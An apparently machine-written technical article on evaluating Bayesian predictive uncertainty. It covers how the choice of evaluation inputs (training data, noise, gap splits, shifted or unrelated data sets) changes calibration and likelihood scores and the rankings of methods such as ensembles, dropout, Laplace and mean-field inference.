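# Where to evaluate Bayesian predictive uncertainty: training data, noise inputs or a separate data set

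## Predictive uncertainty and the inputs at which it is computed

Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the probability distribution that a model gives for an outcome. Bayesian methods obtain that distribution by averaging the predictions of many versions of a model, weighting each version by how plausible it is given the data. People use predictive uncertainty to decide when to trust a prediction, when to send a case to a human expert and where to collect more data.

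A Bayesian model gives an uncertainty for every possible input, including inputs unlike any in its training data. But anyone who wants to check those uncertainties, or correct them during training, can compute them at only some inputs. These evaluation inputs may be the training data, held-out points from the same source, a real data set from another source, or noise inputs, which are artificial inputs made by random sampling or by adding random noise to training inputs. The choice of evaluation inputs can reverse a ranking of methods, and when the inputs are used in a training penalty, it also affects which model the training produces.

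### From uncertain weights to an uncertain prediction

Write $w$ for the weights of a model, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The modeller starts from a prior $p(w)$, which gives each setting of the weights a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w).$$

The data shift probability toward weight settings that fit them well. If the data have no bearing on a weight, its distribution stays the same as the prior.

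To predict the outcome $y$ at a new input $x$, the model averages over all settings, each with its posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw.$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. The posterior can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) describe many approximations in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Most average a few predictions, either from sampled weights or from a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately from different random starts. The training inputs enter the formula only through $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$. The formula applies to any input $x$ and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

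A predictive distribution can be wide for two reasons. The outcome may be random in itself, like the roll of a die, and then no amount of data will narrow it; this is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the data may have left several different functions plausible, and these disagree at $x$. That is epistemic uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. For classification the standard split uses entropy, $H[p]=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same:

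$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between outcome and weights, which is how much an observer would learn about $w$, on average, from seeing the outcome at $x$. Suppose there are two classes and two equally plausible settings of the weights. If both settings give each class 50%, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If one setting gives the first class 99% and the other gives it 1%, the averaged prediction is still 50/50 and the total is still 1 bit. But each setting has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic.

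Stefan Depeweg and colleagues set out this split for Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), together with a version in variances that suits regression:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x,\mathcal{D}]=\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,w)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,w]\big).$$

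The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the algebra suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, since the same scatter can count as aleatoric under one set of features and as epistemic under a richer set. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) objects that people usually want to know how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and that the mutual information only estimates this, sometimes very poorly. A third difficulty matters most for the choice of evaluation inputs. Epistemic uncertainty measures disagreement within the model's own posterior, so if that posterior is wrong, the epistemic uncertainty can be low exactly where the predictions are bad, as *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz et al., 2026) stresses. Whether an evaluation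 reveals this problem depends on the inputs it uses.

### Three scores and their need for labels

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average penalty for having given low probability to what happened,

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\mathcal{D}),$$

and lower is better. It needs the true outcome, the label, for every input. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, counts it among the proper scoring rules, which a forecaster can bring to their best expected value only by predicting the true distribution.

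Expected calibration error (ECE) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The tester sorts the predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 80 of them right, that bin has a gap of 0.10. Accuracy requires labels, so ECE does too. This kind of calibration error is defined only for a set of predictions, so it depends on which predictions are in the set. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a classifier whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence is useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. One could add that its ECE is zero only on the data set where that accuracy was measured. On harder inputs, accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, so ECE rises.

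The last of the three concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data. OOD AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input receives higher uncertainty than a random in-distribution input, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Computing it requires knowing which inputs are OOD, but not their outcome labels.

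These requirements limit where each score can be computed. An image of random pixels has no correct class, so NLL and ECE are meaningless on noise images, and tests there use label-free quantities such as entropy, epistemic variance or OOD AUROC. These quantities measure how much uncertainty there is and how it varies, but not whether the amount is right. No real data set has ground-truth labels for epistemic uncertainty, so Wizgall and colleagues used simulation. They kept the real inputs of 13 data sets and generated the outcomes from a known prior over functions, which let them work out the correct posterior.

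### An average over inputs, in measurement and in training

Each of these scores is an average over some input distribution $q$, so changing $q$ changes the score even if the model stays the same. NLL averages one penalty per input. ECE first averages confidence and accuracy within each bin, then averages the gaps between them across bins. OOD AUROC averages over pairs of inputs, one from each of two distributions, so the tester has to choose both.

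That is the first use of the choice, measuring a finished model. The second is shaping a model while it trains. Here the training loss has an extra term,

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\text{misfit on the training data}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[r(x,w)\big],$$

where $r$ penalises something undesirable at $x$, such as too much confidence, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Evaluation inputs inside such a penalty often go by the name of context points. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) are unusually explicit about $q$ in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, which studies how to find the single most probable function in place of the most probable weights. Their penalty depends on

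$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_X}\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big],$$

where $J(x)$ records how the output at $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. (The logarithm of the determinant of this matrix enters the loss, so strictly the penalty is a function of an average.) They call $p_X$ the evaluation distribution. In a toy regression on the interval from −1 to 1, with 400 training points, the method did best when $p_X$ covered the whole interval, as the test inputs did. When they confined $p_X$ to the stretch between −0.1 and 0.1, the advantage in test error went away.

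Measuring uncertainty on badly chosen inputs gives a misleading number, which a second test on other inputs can correct. Using such inputs to shape uncertainty during training changes the weights, which affects every later prediction. If the same data set is used for both, the test mostly checks whether the penalty worked on the inputs where it was applied. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a detector trained to recognise one OOD data set. It will probably do very well on that data set and fail on others, because inputs can be unusual in practically endless ways.

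### A worked example with two features

All of this is easier to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. Let the prediction be

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,$$

with independent $N(0,1)$ priors on the two weights and noise of variance 1 on the outcomes. There are ten training points. Each has $x_1=+1$ or $x_1=-1$, and all have $x_2=0$, so the second feature never varies.

Method A is the exact posterior. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, precisions (inverse variances) add: each weight starts with its prior precision of 1 and gains the sum of its squared feature values, divided by the noise variance. For $w_1$ that gives $1+10=11$ and a posterior variance of $1/11$. For $w_2$ it gives $1+0=1$, and the variance is still 1, because ten points with $x_2=0$ carry no information about it. The cross term $\sum x_1x_2$ is zero, so the two weights remain independent. The epistemic variance at any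 input is therefore

$$v_A(x)=\frac{x_1^2}{11}+x_2^2.$$

Method B fixes $w_2$ at 0, which might be because someone decided in advance that the second feature was irrelevant, or because a crude approximation to the posterior collapsed in that direction. Its epistemic variance is $v_B(x)=x_1^2/11$. The posterior mean of $w_2$ under method A is also 0, so the two methods make the same best guess at every input, and only their uncertainty can distinguish them.

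Averaging $v_A$ and $v_B$ takes only the mean of $x_1^2$ and the mean of $x_2^2$ over the evaluation inputs:

| Evaluation inputs | Mean of $x_1^2$ | Mean of $x_2^2$ | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Standard normal noise inputs | 1 | 1 | 1.091 | 0.091 |
| Separate set, $x_1=\pm1$, $x_2=\pm0.1$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.091 |

The methods are indistinguishable on the training inputs but differ by a factor of twelve on noise inputs. On the separate set, where the second feature does vary, they differ by about a tenth, which would be easy to miss in a real experiment with error bars. Mutual information shows the same pattern. For Gaussian distributions it equals $\tfrac12\log(1+\text{epistemic variance}/\text{noise variance})$, which is 0.06 bits for both methods at the input $(1,0)$, but 0.53 bits for A and 0.06 bits for B at $(1,1)$.

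The twelvefold gap shows that the methods differ, but not that A is better. If $w_2$ comes from the prior, the expected NLL at $(1,1)$ is 1.79 nats for A and 1.92 for B, so A is better. If the second feature has no effect, the figures are 1.55 and 1.46, so B, which ignores that feature, is better. Labels at inputs where $x_2$ is not zero would show which method is better, but without them the tester has to trust the prior.

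The effect of the choice of inputs also depends on the score. If the training inputs are treated as in-distribution and the separate set as OOD, method A has an AUROC of exactly 1, because its variance is 0.101 at every input in the separate set and 0.091 at every training input, and AUROC depends only on the order. Method B has an AUROC of 0.5 because all its variances are tied. The separate set therefore distinguishes the methods clearly by AUROC, although it barely did so by average variance. This is an artefact of the toy example, in which $x_1^2$ is the same for every input in the two sets. With the noise inputs as OOD, the AUROC is 0.87 for A and 0.32 for B. Method B does worse than chance there because about two thirds of the noise inputs have $x_1$ closer to zero than the training inputs do, and the predictive variance of a line through the origin is smallest near the origin.

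The same arithmetic applies when predictive uncertainty is used to shape the posterior. Suppose a trainer could adjust the posterior variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two weights, under a penalty that depends on the average epistemic variance $v_1\,\mathbb{E}_q[x_1^2]+v_2\,\mathbb{E}_q[x_2^2]$. The derivative of that average with respect to $v_2$ is the mean of $x_2^2$: 0 on the training inputs, 1 on the noise inputs and 0.01 on the separate set. A penalty computed on the training inputs would therefore not affect $v_2$, however large $\lambda$ was, and one computed on the separate set would affect it a hundredth as strongly as one computed on the noise inputs.

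The literature is inconsistent about whether the noise variance affects epistemic uncertainty in this model. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) obtains the epistemic part for Bayesian linear regression by subtracting the noise variance from the total, and says that the remainder has nothing to do with the noise variance. The subtraction does remove the noise term, but the remainder still depends on the noise variance through the posterior. With a noise variance of 4, the same ten points would leave $w_1$ with a variance of $1/(1+10/4)\approx0.29$ instead of 0.09. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) says more accurately that noise in the observations modulates the size of the epistemic uncertainty.

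### What each choice takes for granted

Training data are poorly suited to evaluating predictive uncertainty for two reasons. First, weights that fit the training outcomes have also fitted some of the noise in them, so NLL and ECE on the training set come out too favourable. Held-out points from the same distribution fix this problem. Second, the methods may be indistinguishable at the training inputs, and held-out points from the same distribution do not fix that. In the example, a thousand fresh points with $x_2=0$ would leave the methods just as indistinguishable as the original ten.

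Valdenegro-Toro expects epistemic uncertainty to be close to zero inside the training set. For a linear model with an exact posterior, the average epistemic variance over $N$ training inputs is at most the noise variance times the number of weights divided by $N$, whatever the prior. With two weights, ten points and unit noise variance, the bound is 0.2. A low average on the training inputs is therefore guaranteed in advance and gives no information about directions that the data did not constrain. In-distribution calibration has a similar weakness. Gillis and Trappenberg advise testing on several measures and under shift, because it only weakly predicts calibration elsewhere.

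Using training inputs to shape predictive uncertainty can be actively harmful. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, argue that forcing ensemble members to disagree at training inputs inflates epistemic uncertainty where separately trained networks would be justifiably confident.

Staying with the training distribution is still defensible if every future input will have $x_2=0$. Method B's mistake then does no harm, and a test that exposed it would penalise the method for its behaviour on inputs that never occur.

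Evaluating uncertainty on noise inputs assumes nearly the opposite, that any direction in input space might matter and that all matter about equally. This is reasonable in two dimensions. Noise is also useful when the tester does not know which feature the data failed to cover, since isotropic noise varies them all. The assumption is harder to justify for an image with thousands of pixels, because random pixel values do not look like a photograph, and a model that is uncertain about them may not be uncertain about an unfamiliar photograph. Steger and colleagues consider random sampling from the whole input space infeasible in high dimensions and look for inputs that are both varied and relevant.

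Using a separate data set means assuming that future inputs will depart from the training data in roughly the way that this set does. If future values of $x_2$ are around 0.1, the near-agreement in the table is the right result, because method B understates the epistemic variance by 0.01, which would rarely matter against a noise variance of 1. If they are around 2, method A gives an epistemic variance of 4.09 while method B still gives 0.09, so the near-agreement on the separate set is badly misleading.

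Wizgall and colleagues encountered this problem in real data when they trained 17 methods on the chemical measurements of white wines and used each method's epistemic uncertainty to pick out red wines. Over all the red wines, Bayesian linear regression reached an AUROC of 0.979 and came third, and the ranking of methods agreed closely with the one from their simulated ground truth (0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 no association). When they matched the red and white test wines by distance from the training data, Bayesian linear regression fell to 0.485 and fifteenth place, while a deep ensemble rose from sixth to first with an AUROC of only 0.666. Agreement with the ground-truth ranking dropped to between 0.49 and 0.64. The matched wines could still be told apart, since a classifier with access to the colour labels reached 0.954.

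The linear model's epistemic variance is a quadratic function of the input, of which $x_1^2/11+x_2^2$ is an example. With a weak prior, this variance amounts to the squared distance from the training data, in units of the data's spread. Wizgall and colleagues matched the wines on almost exactly that distance, which explains the linear model's collapse.

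## Regression tests with random held-out points and with gaps in the data

Since about 2015, researchers have usually tested new approximations to the Bayesian posterior on small tables from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) data repository. A typical task is to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. The four tables in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) have between 506 and 1,599 rows and between 8 and 13 features. The tester shuffles the rows, trains the model on most of them, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with new shuffles. *HybridFlow* (2025) describes 20 random splits, with 80% of the rows for training, as standard practice.

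The main score is the test log-likelihood, which is the NLL with its sign reversed, so higher is better. It depends noticeably on how the data are split, and *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns readers not to compare its results with those of papers that used different splits.

### What a high test score shows about the posterior

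Many papers take a high test log-likelihood as a sign that a method has come close to the exact posterior. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) checked this on problems small enough to use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as a reference. HMC is a sampling method that would draw from the exact posterior if it ran for long enough. The paper compared HMC with ten methods that need less computation, including dropout, deep ensembles and probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), which keeps only a mean and a variance for each weight.

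The true function in the first regression problem was $0.1x^3$. The 80 training inputs lay between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4, and the 200 test inputs covered the range from −4 to 4. In the gap between −1 and 1, the predictive distribution was wide for HMC, the reference method, and narrow for PBP. Yet PBP had the best test log-likelihood, −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC. Seven of the ten methods scored higher than HMC, while stochastic gradient HMC, whose predictions were the most similar to HMC's, had the lowest score, −0.53.

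Coverage, the share of test outcomes inside the 95% prediction interval, was 1.00 for every method, so the interval widths are more useful for comparing them. Noise alone, with a variance of 0.25, accounts for a width of 1.96. HMC's intervals had an average width of 3.09, but PBP's averaged only 2.01, which leaves almost nothing for epistemic uncertainty.

The test inputs covered the gap here, so they were not the problem. The prior allowed functions that vary much more than $0.1x^3$, and HMC reproduced the uncertainty that this prior implies. The true curve happened to run smoothly through the gap, close to PBP's mean prediction, so PBP gave a better forecast than HMC even though it approximated the posterior less accurately.

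In a second problem, Yao and colleagues chose a wavier function that suited the prior, with only two training points in the middle third of the range. PBP fell from first place to last, with a log-likelihood of −106.78 and coverage of 0.32, while HMC had −1.40 and 0.86. The scores were a reasonable but imperfect guide to the quality of the approximation here. Black-box α-divergence, another approximate method, had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble (−5.41 against −6.65), although its mean predictions had about twice the error. With real data, it is hard to know which of the two situations applies.

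Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, showed that the same thing can happen without a neural network or a poorly chosen model. Write $p^*$ for the true distribution of outcomes and $\hat p$ for a method's predictive distribution. Then, averaged over the test inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\log\hat p(y)\big]=-H[p^*]-\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*\,\|\,\hat p\big).$$

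The entropy $H[p^*]$ is the same for every method. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as $\hat p$ departs from $p^*$. The exact posterior does not appear in the formula, so a method can score better by approximating it less closely. Deshpande and colleagues generated ten points from a linear model and fitted a model of the correct form. As they widened an approximate posterior, the log-likelihood rose clearly above that of the exact posterior, then fell. The score therefore favoured a posterior that was too wide, whereas in the cubic problem it had favoured one that was too narrow.

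### Random held-out points lie among the training points

The inputs are a further problem on the UCI tables, because a random split never withholds a whole region. In the concrete table, for example, 824 of the 1,030 rows are used for training. For any one feature, ignoring ties, a held-out row falls outside the range of the training values only if its value is the largest or smallest of 825, which has a probability of about 0.2%. If the rows are sorted by that feature, about 96% of held-out rows have at least one training row directly next to them, since each neighbour has an 80% chance of being in the training set. With many features, a held-out row can still be far from every training row, but it is typically no farther from them than they are from one another. A combination of feature values that never occurs in the table will also be missing from both sets, like the inputs with $x_2\neq0$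 in the two-feature example.

In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) raised this objection to the UCI benchmark and built a different test from the same tables. They sorted the rows by one feature, withheld the middle third as the test set and trained on the outer two thirds, using a tenth of those rows to tune settings. They did this for each feature, so a table with eight features gave eight "gap splits". A good method should have in-between uncertainty, meaning that its predictions are less certain between two clusters of data than at the clusters.

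They compared five ways of training small networks:

- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training keeps the single most probable setting of the weights, so it has no epistemic uncertainty.
- Mean-field variational inference fits a Gaussian to the posterior and treats all weights as independent.
- Full-covariance variational inference also fits a Gaussian, but lets the weights be correlated.
- Sampled Laplace centres a Gaussian on the MAP weights, takes its spread from the curvature of the posterior there, and runs the network with weights drawn from it.
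- Linearised Laplace uses the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its linear approximation in the weights.

The methods differed most on the energy data, which describe buildings, and the naval data, which describe ship propulsion plants. These are the average test log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer and the tanh activation function, with standard errors for the gap splits:

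| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | −1.12 | −104.53 ± 61.60 | 5.48 | −260.25 ± 47.20 |
| Mean-field variational | −0.82 | −100.16 ± 59.45 | 5.79 | −385.33 ± 82.47 |
| Full-covariance variational | −1.76 | −9.22 ± 4.18 | 3.37 | 2.18 ± 0.13 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.49 ± 2.81 | 6.40 | −15.66 ± 4.26 |
| Sampled Laplace | −2.77 | −14.08 ± 7.03 | 3.19 | 2.20 ± 0.14 |

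(Log-likelihoods can be positive because the probability density of a continuous outcome can exceed 1.)

Mean-field inference and linearised Laplace tied exactly on random splits of the energy data but differed by 94 nats per test point on the gap splits. On the naval data, moving from random to gap splits almost reversed the ranking. Sampled Laplace rose from last place to first, and mean-field inference fell from second place to last. A mean-field network with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,a)$, did even worse, with its score falling from 6.04 to −1,961.52.

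Foong and colleagues concluded that only linearised Laplace did well on the random splits without failing catastrophically on the gap splits. That is generous given its drop of 22 nats on the naval data, which means that the density it gave to the true outcome shrank, on geometric average, by a factor of more than three billion. Two other methods did far better on the naval gaps, but both had scored poorly on the random splits, and sampled Laplace gave error bars that filled the whole plot on a one-dimensional toy problem. A method that is too uncertain everywhere will score well on a test that mainly exposes overconfidence, so the gap scores are only meaningful alongside the random-split scores.

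On the seven data sets other than energy and naval, mean-field inference and linearised Laplace performed comparably, and on three of them even MAP was competitive. Withholding a region exposes overconfidence only if the model's predictions there are wrong, as they were in the energy and naval gaps.

### Why independent weights give too little uncertainty in a gap

In a follow-up, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that part of this failure is built into the approximations. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and hold the first layer fixed. If the output weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ vary independently, the variance of the output is

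$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max\big(0,a_i(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so each squared term is convex (bowl-shaped), and so is their sum. On the line segment between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. So if the variance is low at two clusters of data, it is also low everywhere between them.

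The result applies directly to Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off hidden units at random during prediction and uses the spread of the resulting predictions as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In mean-field inference the first-layer weights vary too, and the bound is looser. For example, on a line segment through the origin, the variance at any point nearer the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. Neither bound applies when the weights are correlated, because a change in one weight can offset a change in another. The function can then bend in many ways inside the gap and still pass through the data on either side.

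Two hidden layers can in principle represent any continuous mean and variance, but training did not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues compared deeper networks with a Gaussian process that gives the exact posterior for an infinitely wide network. The networks were often ten times too confident between the clusters. Even when training started from a solution with the right uncertainty, it removed that uncertainty. HMC on a one-layer network agreed closely with the Gaussian process, so in these experiments the overconfidence came from the approximation, not the model. Whether an exact posterior should always be uncertain in a gap is a separate question.

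They also found a practical drawback on the naval data, this time without gap splits. In active learning, a model picks the rows to be labelled, usually those where it is most uncertain. Each method started with 5 random rows and added 50. The Gaussian process reached a test error of 0.04 when it chose rows by its own uncertainty and 0.12 when rows were chosen at random. For the one-layer mean-field network, the errors were 0.94 and 0.15, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. When it chose by uncertainty, the network picked no rows from many of the clusters, including all of those nearest the centre of the data.

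Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, applied gap splits to eight UCI tables. When they computed OOD AUROC, they counted a point from the gap only if the prediction there was worse than 90% of the predictions on ordinary held-out points, so a model is not penalised for being confident and right in the gap. Methods other than mean-field inference and dropout can also lose their uncertainty in gaps. On a synthetic problem with three tight clusters of training points, both a ten-network ensemble and a network with the standard kind of random prior lost their uncertainty between the clusters, while a network with a prior that they defined directly over functions kept it.

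### Training and testing on complementary regions

Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, also trained and tested on separate regions, but put the test region at the edges of the input range. They sampled 500 noisy points from the curve $\sin(10x)\,x^2$ and rescaled the inputs. They then trained on the 370 points between −1.7 and 1.7 and tested on the 130 points outside that range. They measured prediction error and coverage, and left out the test log-likelihood because of Deshpande and colleagues' findings.

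These results were nearly the opposite of those from the gap splits. In ReLU networks, HMC had lower error than mean-field inference but covered the true curve less often, with coverage of almost zero. With 200 hidden units, neither method showed the hoped-for increase in uncertainty outside the training range.

The position of the test region may explain part of the disagreement. The convexity result limits the variance between clusters of data but not beyond them, where a convex variance can keep growing. A mean-field network can therefore fail in a gap between clusters but perform tolerably outside them.

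That does not explain why HMC, the reference in the other studies, did so badly. Sheinkman and Wade had already seen it underestimate uncertainty inside the training range, and suggested that the sampler might have explored only part of the posterior. Their runs kept one or two thousand samples after a thousand warm-up steps. But when they averaged ten runs from different starting points for a network of 20 units, coverage hardly improved. Averaging should have helped if each run had been stuck in a different part of the posterior, though all ten may have been stuck in similar parts. One curve in one dimension cannot settle why HMC did badly, and it is weak evidence that mean-field inference is generally better away from the data.

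### Rankings that flip on a fixed test set

The ranking changes described so far all came with a change of test inputs or data set. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, found that rankings can flip even when the test set stays the same. They drew 50 random training sets at each of several sizes, trained six methods from scratch on each set, and scored them all on one fixed test set. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed outcome, integrated over all possible outcomes. A lower score is better. They then used the 50 results per method to compute the posterior probability that one method has a better average score than another.

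On synthetic data, the probability that Monte Carlo dropout beats deep ensembles was 0.014 with 30 training points and 1.000 with 50. On the energy data it was 1.000 with 50 points and 0.019 with 200. On the concrete data it was 0.450 with 200 points, so the comparison was still undecided.

These probabilities concern averages over many training sets, and a single experiment is much less reliable. With 50 training points on the synthetic data, the averages for dropout and ensembles differed by 0.015, while the standard deviation between training sets was 0.015 for dropout and 0.017 for ensembles. Zhan and colleagues calculated that a new experiment would rank the two methods in the same order with a probability of only 72%, so more than a quarter of experiments with one training set would give the wrong order even if the test inputs stayed the same.

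The flips on the synthetic and energy data followed the size of the training set, so chance is not the only cause. Gap splits also change the training set size, because they remove a third of the rows. To attribute a difference between random and gap splits to the inputs, one should train on the same number of rows in both cases, repeat each case several times and check that the difference exceeds the spread between repeats.

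The naval result of Foong and colleagues would probably hold under such a check. Mean-field inference trailed linearised Laplace by about 370 nats, more than four standard errors, and about 8,000 rows were left for training. The energy result is less certain. The 94-nat difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, and it comes from eight splits with 512 training rows each. Each split withheld the middle of a different feature, and the large standard error suggests that a few features account for most of the difference.

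## Image, medical and language tests that move away from the training data

A gap split withholds part of one feature's range. This does not suit images, because a single pixel means little by itself, so testers distort the test images by increasing amounts or give the classifier a different data set. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) did both in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, and much later work on distribution shift starts from their comparison. They argued that tests of predictive uncertainty are most meaningful under shift. A correction made after training can calibrate a network well on in-distribution data and still fail when the inputs change even slightly.

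### Distorted inputs and unrelated data sets

Distorted inputs keep their labels (a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog), so the tester can measure accuracy, NLL and ECE as the distortion grows. Ideally, confidence falls as much as accuracy does. With unrelated data, as with noise images, the tester can use only label-free scores, because the inputs have no correct label. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles has no correct answer for a photograph of a house number.

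Ovadia and colleagues ran six tests:

| Training data | Shifted inputs | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Rotated or sideways-shifted digits | Not-MNIST (letters) |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 16 corruptions at 5 intensities | SVHN (house numbers) |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | The same corruptions | None |
| 10 of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups | Posts on the other 10 topics | Sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark |
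| Criteo (37 million ad records) | Random replacement of categories | None |
| DNA from 10 classes of bacteria | None | DNA from 60 other classes |

The image corruptions come from a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich and include noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness. Each is applied at five intensities, which gives 80 corrupted versions of a test set. The shifted newsgroup posts amount to a second OOD set, because a post on an unseen topic has no correct label either.

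The comparison covered seven methods: a plain network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, mean-field variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that act only on the last layer. No method used shifted data before the test. Besides accuracy, NLL and ECE, Ovadia and colleagues reported the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, like NLL, but it penalizes extreme mistakes less. If the true class is given a probability of zero, the Brier score is at most 2, whereas the NLL is infinite.

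### Temperature scaling

A classification network outputs one number for each class, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits $z_c$ by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then leave its weights alone.
2. Run it on labelled validation data from the training distribution and store the logits.
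3. Find the value of $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on those data.
4. Divide the logits by that $T$ in every later prediction.

A temperature above 1 makes every prediction less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that tuning the temperature alone was enough to calibrate networks well on in-distribution test data.

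A temperature chosen on validation data can be too low for shifted images. Suppose a two-class network always has a gap of 4 between its logits, which means 98% confidence, but gets only 88% of the validation images right. The best temperature is about 2, which lowers the confidence to 88%. If blurring the images shrinks the gap to 3 and reduces accuracy to 60%, the scaled network is 82% confident. Its calibration error is then 0.22, compared with 0.35 for the unscaled network. The blurred images needed a temperature of about 7, which could not have been determined from the validation data.

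Gillis and Trappenberg write that calibration after training corrects the scale of confidence but does not make confidence properly reflect what the model has not learned.

### Calibration on corrupted images

The measured calibration errors follow the same pattern. The table gives quartiles of ECE over the corrupted versions of each test set. A method's lower quartile reflects the corruptions it handles well, most of which are mild, and its upper quartile reflects those it handles badly.

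| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
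| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower calibration error than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile. It also removes less of the plain network's error at the upper quartile (38%) than at the lower one (61%). On ImageNet, the reduction falls from 46% to 21%. Someone who tested only on clean or slightly corrupted images would have little reason to use an ensemble of ten networks.

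The ranking of mean-field inference also changes. By Brier score on CIFAR-10, it is sixth of the seven methods at the lower quartile and second at the upper quartile. On MNIST, it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test digits but beat every other method by a wide margin under strong shift. In the larger tests, it did badly on the advertising data, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. They concluded that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings on other data sets.

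Their summary also says that dropout consistently outperformed temperature scaling on the image data. That is true of ECE, but not of the Brier score on ImageNet, where the median was 0.754 for dropout, 0.726 for temperature scaling, 0.733 for the plain network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

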